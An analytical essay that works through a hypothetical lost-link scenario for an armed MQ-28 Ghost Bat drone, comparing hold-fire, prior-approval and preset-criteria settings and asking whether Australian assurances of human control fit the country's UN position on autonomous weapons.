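At Woomera, the custodian's permission reached the Ghost Bat and the aircraft fired. In a war, the permission might never arrive, because an enemy would have good reason to jam the link. In the hypothetical mission below, a Ghost Bat takes on a job that Boeing and the RAAF have already rehearsed, but loses the link at a bad moment. Its next move then depends on decisions people made earlier.

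### The mission and the clock

An E-7A Wedgetail patrols over the sea. A Ghost Bat carrying one AIM-120 missile flies 100 km ahead to screen it. After the June 2025 trial with an E-7A, Boeing described this role as "flying ahead of and protecting crewed assets".

An unidentified aircraft appears, heading straight for them. It doesn't answer the friend-or-foe signal, and the Ghost Bat's software labels it a hostile fighter. When the two aircraft are 40 km apart, the Ghost Bat sends the custodian on the E-7A a request for permission to attack. The link fails five seconds later, before a reply arrives.

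Mach 0.9 at high altitude is about 265 metres a second. If both aircraft fly at that speed, they close at 530 metres a second and cover the 40 km in about 75 seconds. The custodian has much less time than that, because the missile has to leave well before the aircraft meet. Assume that the Ghost Bat must fire before the gap falls to 20 km, and that its missile averages 900 metres a second. Both figures are illustrative. The engagement then runs like this:

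- *0 seconds.* The aircraft are 40 km apart, and the Ghost Bat requests permission.

- *5 seconds.* They are 37 km apart, and the link fails.

- *38 seconds.* They are 20 km apart, and the Ghost Bat has its last chance to fire.

- *55 seconds.* A missile fired at the last chance reaches the target.

- *75 seconds.* The aircraft meet, if neither has turned away or shot the other down.

So even with a perfect link, the custodian would have 38 seconds to read the request, check the target and answer. At 20 seconds per decision, two requests that arrived together would take 40 seconds, so the second answer would come too late.

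If the custodian had pressed "approve" just as the link failed, they wouldn't know whether the Ghost Bat had received the message and was about to fire. An approval could also get through late, after the situation had changed. The RAAF needs a rule for when an unanswered request expires, whatever else it decides about lost links.

### What the aircraft could do next

Neither Boeing nor the RAAF has said how an armed Ghost Bat would behave here. There are at least three ways to set it up.

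Under the *hold fire and return* setting, the aircraft flies home without attacking if it doesn't have permission. This keeps a person in the loop, and Australia's 2019 argument permits the setting but doesn't require it. This setting needs the fewest limits, although friendly forces would have to recognise a silent jet coming towards them, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 failed to do.

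The rule's obvious drawback is that the fighter gets past the screen, though in this mission that may matter less than it seems. The Ghost Bat has no pilot to protect, so it can take the risk of waiting when a crewed fighter can't. The E-7A is still 140 km from the contact when the Ghost Bat makes its request. If the E-7A turned and fled at 235 metres a second, a contact that stayed at Mach 0.9 would gain less than 2 km on it each minute. A fighter that went supersonic would gain much faster, and it might carry a missile with a very long range, so the E-7A's crew would still be in danger. The rule would also give an enemy more reason to use jamming.

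The Ghost Bat could *continue under earlier approval* if a person had already approved an attack on this particular aircraft and the approval remained valid after the link was lost. In this mission the reply never arrived, so the custodian would have had to decide earlier. They might have marked the aircraft when it was 80 km away and told the Ghost Bat that it could attack if it lost the link.

A person approved this attack, so there was a human in the loop. But once the link fails, nobody is on the loop, because nobody can withdraw the approval. At the same closing speed, the Ghost Bat would fire up to 113 seconds after the human decision. The 2019 argument would fairly clearly permit this. Under the UN expert group's working characterization, as its chair explained it, the weapon might not count as autonomous in this attack, because a person picked the target.

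The approval would need an expiry time of about two minutes and a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. It should also lapse if the sensors lose the target, even briefly. Otherwise the Ghost Bat might treat a different aircraft nearby as the approved target.

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* describes one way to write such an approval. Under an advance control directive, the machine compares what it senses with scenarios that people worked through beforehand, and acts only within the options they authorised. It records what it does and sends the commander the record once communications resume. Devitt leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to each directive, so somebody in the RAAF would still have to set the two-minute limit.

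*Engage anything that meets preset criteria.* The aircraft attacks any contact in its area that gives no friendly reply, is heading for the E-7A and is classified by the software as a fighter. Nobody has approved this particular attack or can stop it, so a person is neither in the loop nor on it. In the terms of the planning concept written for the ADF in 2020, this would be "human starts the loop".

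A Ghost Bat that fires whenever a contact meets three criteria is merely automated by Joyce's definition, because it follows a script, but it is still an autonomous weapon by the usual description. It is therefore little reassurance about this setting that the aircraft isn't "fully autonomous".

On Sanders's reading, the 2019 argument could permit this too, but the limits would have to do all the work. At a minimum, they should include:

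- an area of sea that airliners are avoiding, and a short period of operation

- a single type of target, and a maximum number of shots

- a rule for breaking off if another aircraft comes too close

- a measured error rate that lawyers and commanders have accepted

The criteria would also have to be hard to fake. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95 per cent confident it sees a truck when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels. The confidence score measures how well the object matches what the software learned, so an enemy can raise the score with a decoy. Australia told the UN in 2018 that unpredictable systems have no military utility. By that standard, this setting makes sense only where people can predict what will meet the criteria.

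The choice between the three depends on risk. The Canberra Working Group suggests that riskier uses need more recent authorisation, from a higher level of command. A custodian could reasonably give a two-minute approval for one contact, but a senior commander should probably decide whether to allow attacks on preset criteria. For this mission, holding fire seems the best default, unless the E-7A cannot escape.

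### An airliner enters the area

Suppose an airliner is also flying at 250 metres a second on a course that will take it close to the contact. When the Ghost Bat requests permission, the airliner is 18 km from the point where the missile would hit, which looks safe. It is 8.5 km away by the last chance to fire, and about 4 km away when the missile arrives. The missile, guided by its own radar, could conceivably home in on the airliner instead.

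The E-7A's radar would probably show all this clearly, and the custodian, knowing about the airliner, would refuse or cancel the attack if they could. But with the link down, they can't send the Ghost Bat any instructions.

If the Ghost Bat holds fire, the airliner is in no danger from it. Under the earlier approval, the outcome depends on a rule that somebody wrote in advance. The custodian might not have considered the airliner, which was still about 37 km from the point of impact when they marked the contact. A rule against firing when another aircraft is within 5 km of the expected point of impact would allow the launch, because the airliner is 8.5 km away at that moment. A better rule would add the distance an airliner can travel during the missile's 17-second flight, which is just over 4 km. The Ghost Bat would then hold fire, because the airliner is within the new limit of about 9.3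 km.

Even the better rule works only if the Ghost Bat can itself detect the airliner. Airliners normally broadcast their position, but the RAAF could hardly rely on those broadcasts during a war, when the enemy may be jamming several frequencies at once.

A second danger of preset criteria is that the Ghost Bat might select the airliner as its target. The airliner flies nearly as fast as the suspected fighter, so speed would hardly distinguish them. If the airliner's transponder had failed and its route led towards the E-7A, it would meet two of the three criteria, leaving only the classification software to protect its passengers.

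### The decisions behind the mission

People would have had to choose the lost-link setting, build it, test it and train others to use it. Going through the nine stages shows how much of this work the public can check for the Ghost Bat.

1. *Legal and policy framework.* The government has to want an uncrewed aircraft that shoots down others, and then decide whether it may ever do so while out of contact. It has clearly made the first decision. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025), the defence industry minister's office announced the E-7A trial as progress on a "next generation combat drone". The Parliament of Australia chapter on uncrewed systems adds that the 2024 investment plan sets aside A$4.3–5.3 billion for the RAAF's uncrewed aircraft.

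The closest thing to an answer on the second decision is the Australian Department of Defence's March 2026 AI policy, which requires AI to be resilient to interference, with "provisions for the risk of failure". There should therefore be a plan for a jammed link, but the policy doesn't specify whether that plan may include an attack.

2. *Design and development.* Engineers have to write the lost-link behaviour, the firing criteria and the rule for breaking off. The Woomera shot showed that the Ghost Bat can take a conditional order and choose its own moment to release a missile, which is most of what the earlier-approval setting needs. There is no similar public evidence about a rule for breaking off.

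Defence scientists helped produce a method under which contractors on riskier AI projects would write a legal, ethical and assurance plan. In 2021 Devitt and Copeland noted that Defence hadn't formally adopted it. Boeing didn't mention such a plan when it announced the missile test.

3. *Testing, evaluation and review.* The testers need to cut the link to an armed aircraft and see what it does, and the lawyers need to review the setting that commanders intend to use. Air Vice-Marshal Hogan told Parliament in November 2025 that the Ghost Bat had flown "170-odd hours in over 100 flights", but no public account describes such a test.

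Defence has promised the legal review. Sanders and Copeland (2020) suggest in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a field review could cover small operational changes. Switching a Ghost Bat from waiting for permission to attacking on preset criteria would surely be too large a change for a field review alone.

4. *Acceptance, training and certification.* Someone has to certify that the aircraft is airworthy and that the custodian is competent. By Devitt's summary of the 2019 paper, this stage includes legal training. According to *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Wing Commander Parsons finished Boeing's course in June 2024. That was a course for the programme's test period, and the public accounts don't show what an E-7A custodian would have to learn. They don't describe the aircraft's airworthiness certification either. With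 service planned for 2028, some of this may not exist yet.

5. *Pre-deployment selection.* Planners would have to choose a Ghost Bat over a crewed fighter, and choose its missile. The RAAF has rehearsed the screening role but has announced no combat deployment, so there is no actual choice to examine.

The timing depends heavily on which missile is used. According to Janes, Conroy, the minister, said in February 2026 that the European weapon he wanted to test would be long-range. At the speed assumed above, a missile fired from 40 km instead of 20 km would take 34 seconds to arrive, during which an airliner could fly more than 8 km.

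6. *Weapon use parameters.* This is the most important stage for the mission, because commanders would now select the lost-link setting, the area, the expiry time and the distance for breaking off. The public evidence for it is very thin. The aircraft at Woomera had firing parameters, but Boeing didn't publish them. The most detailed public proposals come from outside the government. The Canberra Working Group would have staff load the engagement criteria before take-off, and Devitt's directive would list the authorised missions and who is responsible for each function.

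7. *Pre-deployment certification and training.* The crew should practise losing the link with the same settings it will use on the operation. Devitt suggests slowing fast engagements down in a simulator so that people can work through each decision, and a crew could easily spend an hour on these 38 seconds.

The RAAF has practised some tasks. According to the Australian Department of Defence, RAAF armament technicians had to develop new procedures for lifting the missile onto the Ghost Bat, which sits much lower than a Super Hornet. The Combined Experimental Operation Flight took part, and its name suggests that it isn't yet preparing for combat. Its public accounts don't mention lost-link drills.

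8. *Strategic and military controls for the use of force.* The National Security Committee of Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs, acts as the legal and ethical authority for deploying the ADF, according to The Forge's *Australian Defence Force’s legal and ethical responsibilities for the use of force*. Commanders would then issue rules of engagement. For this mission, the rules have to cover whether the custodian may approve an attack on a contact that hasn't fired, and whether the approval survives a lost link.

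Sanders points to an existing six-step ADF targeting process that incorporates the law of armed conflict, and expects orders for autonomous weapons to need more detail than usual. The custodian's approval belongs at this stage, and a human gave approval in both weapons tests. The Ghost Bat's rules of engagement aren't available, and Australia has good reason to keep them secret because an enemy could exploit them.

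9. *After-action evaluation.* From the fifth second onwards, nobody on the E-7A could receive the Ghost Bat's own data. Investigators would need the aircraft's record of what it sensed and why it fired. If the fighter shot the Ghost Bat down over the sea, they might never recover it, unless the aircraft had sent its reasoning along with the original request. The 2026 policy requires after-action evaluation and reviews of incidents, and Devitt reports that the 2019 paper calls for an auditable trail of decisions. How the RAAF would do this for a Ghost Bat is unclear.

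In the table, "shown" means an event or published decision supports the point, and "asserted" means the point rests on a promise from officials or in a policy. "Not found" means the point doesn't appear in the AI policy, the parliamentary evidence or the published accounts of the tests, though Defence may have decided it privately or published it elsewhere.

| Stage | What this mission needs | Public evidence for the Ghost Bat | Mark |
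|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | A decision on attacks while out of contact | Funding and a combat role, plus a general AI policy | Combat role shown; lost-link policy not found |
| 2. Design and development | Lost-link behaviour and a rule for breaking off | A conditional order to fire worked at Woomera | Firing shown; the rest not found |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Lost-link tests, error rates and legal advice | Two weapons tests and a general promise of legal review | Review asserted; lost-link tests and error rates not found |
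| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | A certified aircraft and a qualified custodian | An RAAF operator completed Boeing's course | Early training shown; certification not found |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | A choice of aircraft and missile | A rehearsal of the screening role, but no announced combat deployment | Not found |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | A lost-link setting, area, expiry time and distance for breaking off | Firing parameters existed, but Boeing did not publish them | Not found |
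| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Lost-link practice with the real settings | Trials and exercises, with no account of such practice | Not found |
| 8. Strategic and military controls | Cabinet approval, rules of engagement and approval of the attack | Cabinet's general role, and a human approval in both tests | Approval in tests shown; rules not found |
| 9. After-action evaluation | A surviving record and someone to review it | General requirements in the AI policy | Asserted |

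### Does the UN argument fit the public assurances?

Approval of the attack is the best-documented human decision in the table, but Australia told the UN that it could sometimes do without this approval. In those cases, the weapon use parameters would have to replace it, and the public knows almost nothing about them.

Public assurances about the Ghost Bat focus largely on the person who approves an attack. Hogan assured Parliament that a person is always in control, and Boeing has made a similar promise. Both have said much less about error rates, legal limits or the boundaries of a patrol area, although Australia's diplomats would count all of these as human control.

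The two positions are compatible if approval is a policy choice, because a government can be stricter than it thinks the law requires. On this reading, the law requires adequate control over the whole attack, and a person's approval at release is one way to provide part of that control. Defence keeps a person there because it doesn't yet trust the Ghost Bat's software enough to do without that approval.

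This reading has decent support. The 2026 policy lets officials choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Devitt and Copeland report that in 2019 the RAAF said it would continuously evaluate which decisions machines can make and which humans must make. Joyce wrote that the Ghost Bat can't "yet" make lethal decisions independently. On this reading, Hogan's "always" describes how the RAAF operates the aircraft now, and Defence could change this later without contradicting anything Australia told the UN.

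The positions conflict if the assurances mean what most listeners would assume, that an armed drone is acceptable *because* a person decides on each attack. Hogan said "always" and foreign minister Penny Wong, in her Security Council speech on life-and-death decisions, said "never", both without conditions. If the person is essential, the 2019 argument fails for this aircraft, because good testing and strict limits can't replace that person. Otherwise, officials have been reassuring the public with a safeguard they consider optional.

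A lost link makes it hard to hold both positions without explaining them. After the fifth second, nobody can steer the Ghost Bat, stop it or approve anything. If control means the ability to intervene, Hogan's assurance is no longer true then, and the aircraft should at least hold fire. If control includes limits that people set beforehand, the assurance stays true even while the aircraft attacks on preset criteria, which few in Hogan's audience would have expected. Of the three settings, only holding fire satisfies both meanings. The earlier approval nearly does, provided the public accepts that a decision made two minutes before still counts as a decision about this attack.

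The first reading is probably closer to what officials intend. They were describing an aircraft still in testing, and none of them has proposed letting it attack without approval. But they haven't said that approval is only a current policy, or what evidence they would need before dropping it.

Relying so heavily on one person also exposes that person to unfair blame. Devitt and Copeland cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator, rather than the wider system, takes the blame for a failure. If the missile hit the airliner, the custodian who had marked the contact two minutes earlier would be the obvious person to blame, but whoever set the break-off distance at 5 km might have made the more serious mistake.

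Defence could resolve much of the ambiguity by promising that a Ghost Bat without a link will never begin an attack that a person hasn't approved. This would rule out attacks based on preset criteria alone, but a person could still give a short-lived approval before the link is lost. The promise would have a real disadvantage because it would confirm to an enemy that early jamming can prevent an attack, though a capable enemy would presumably try to jam the link anyway.
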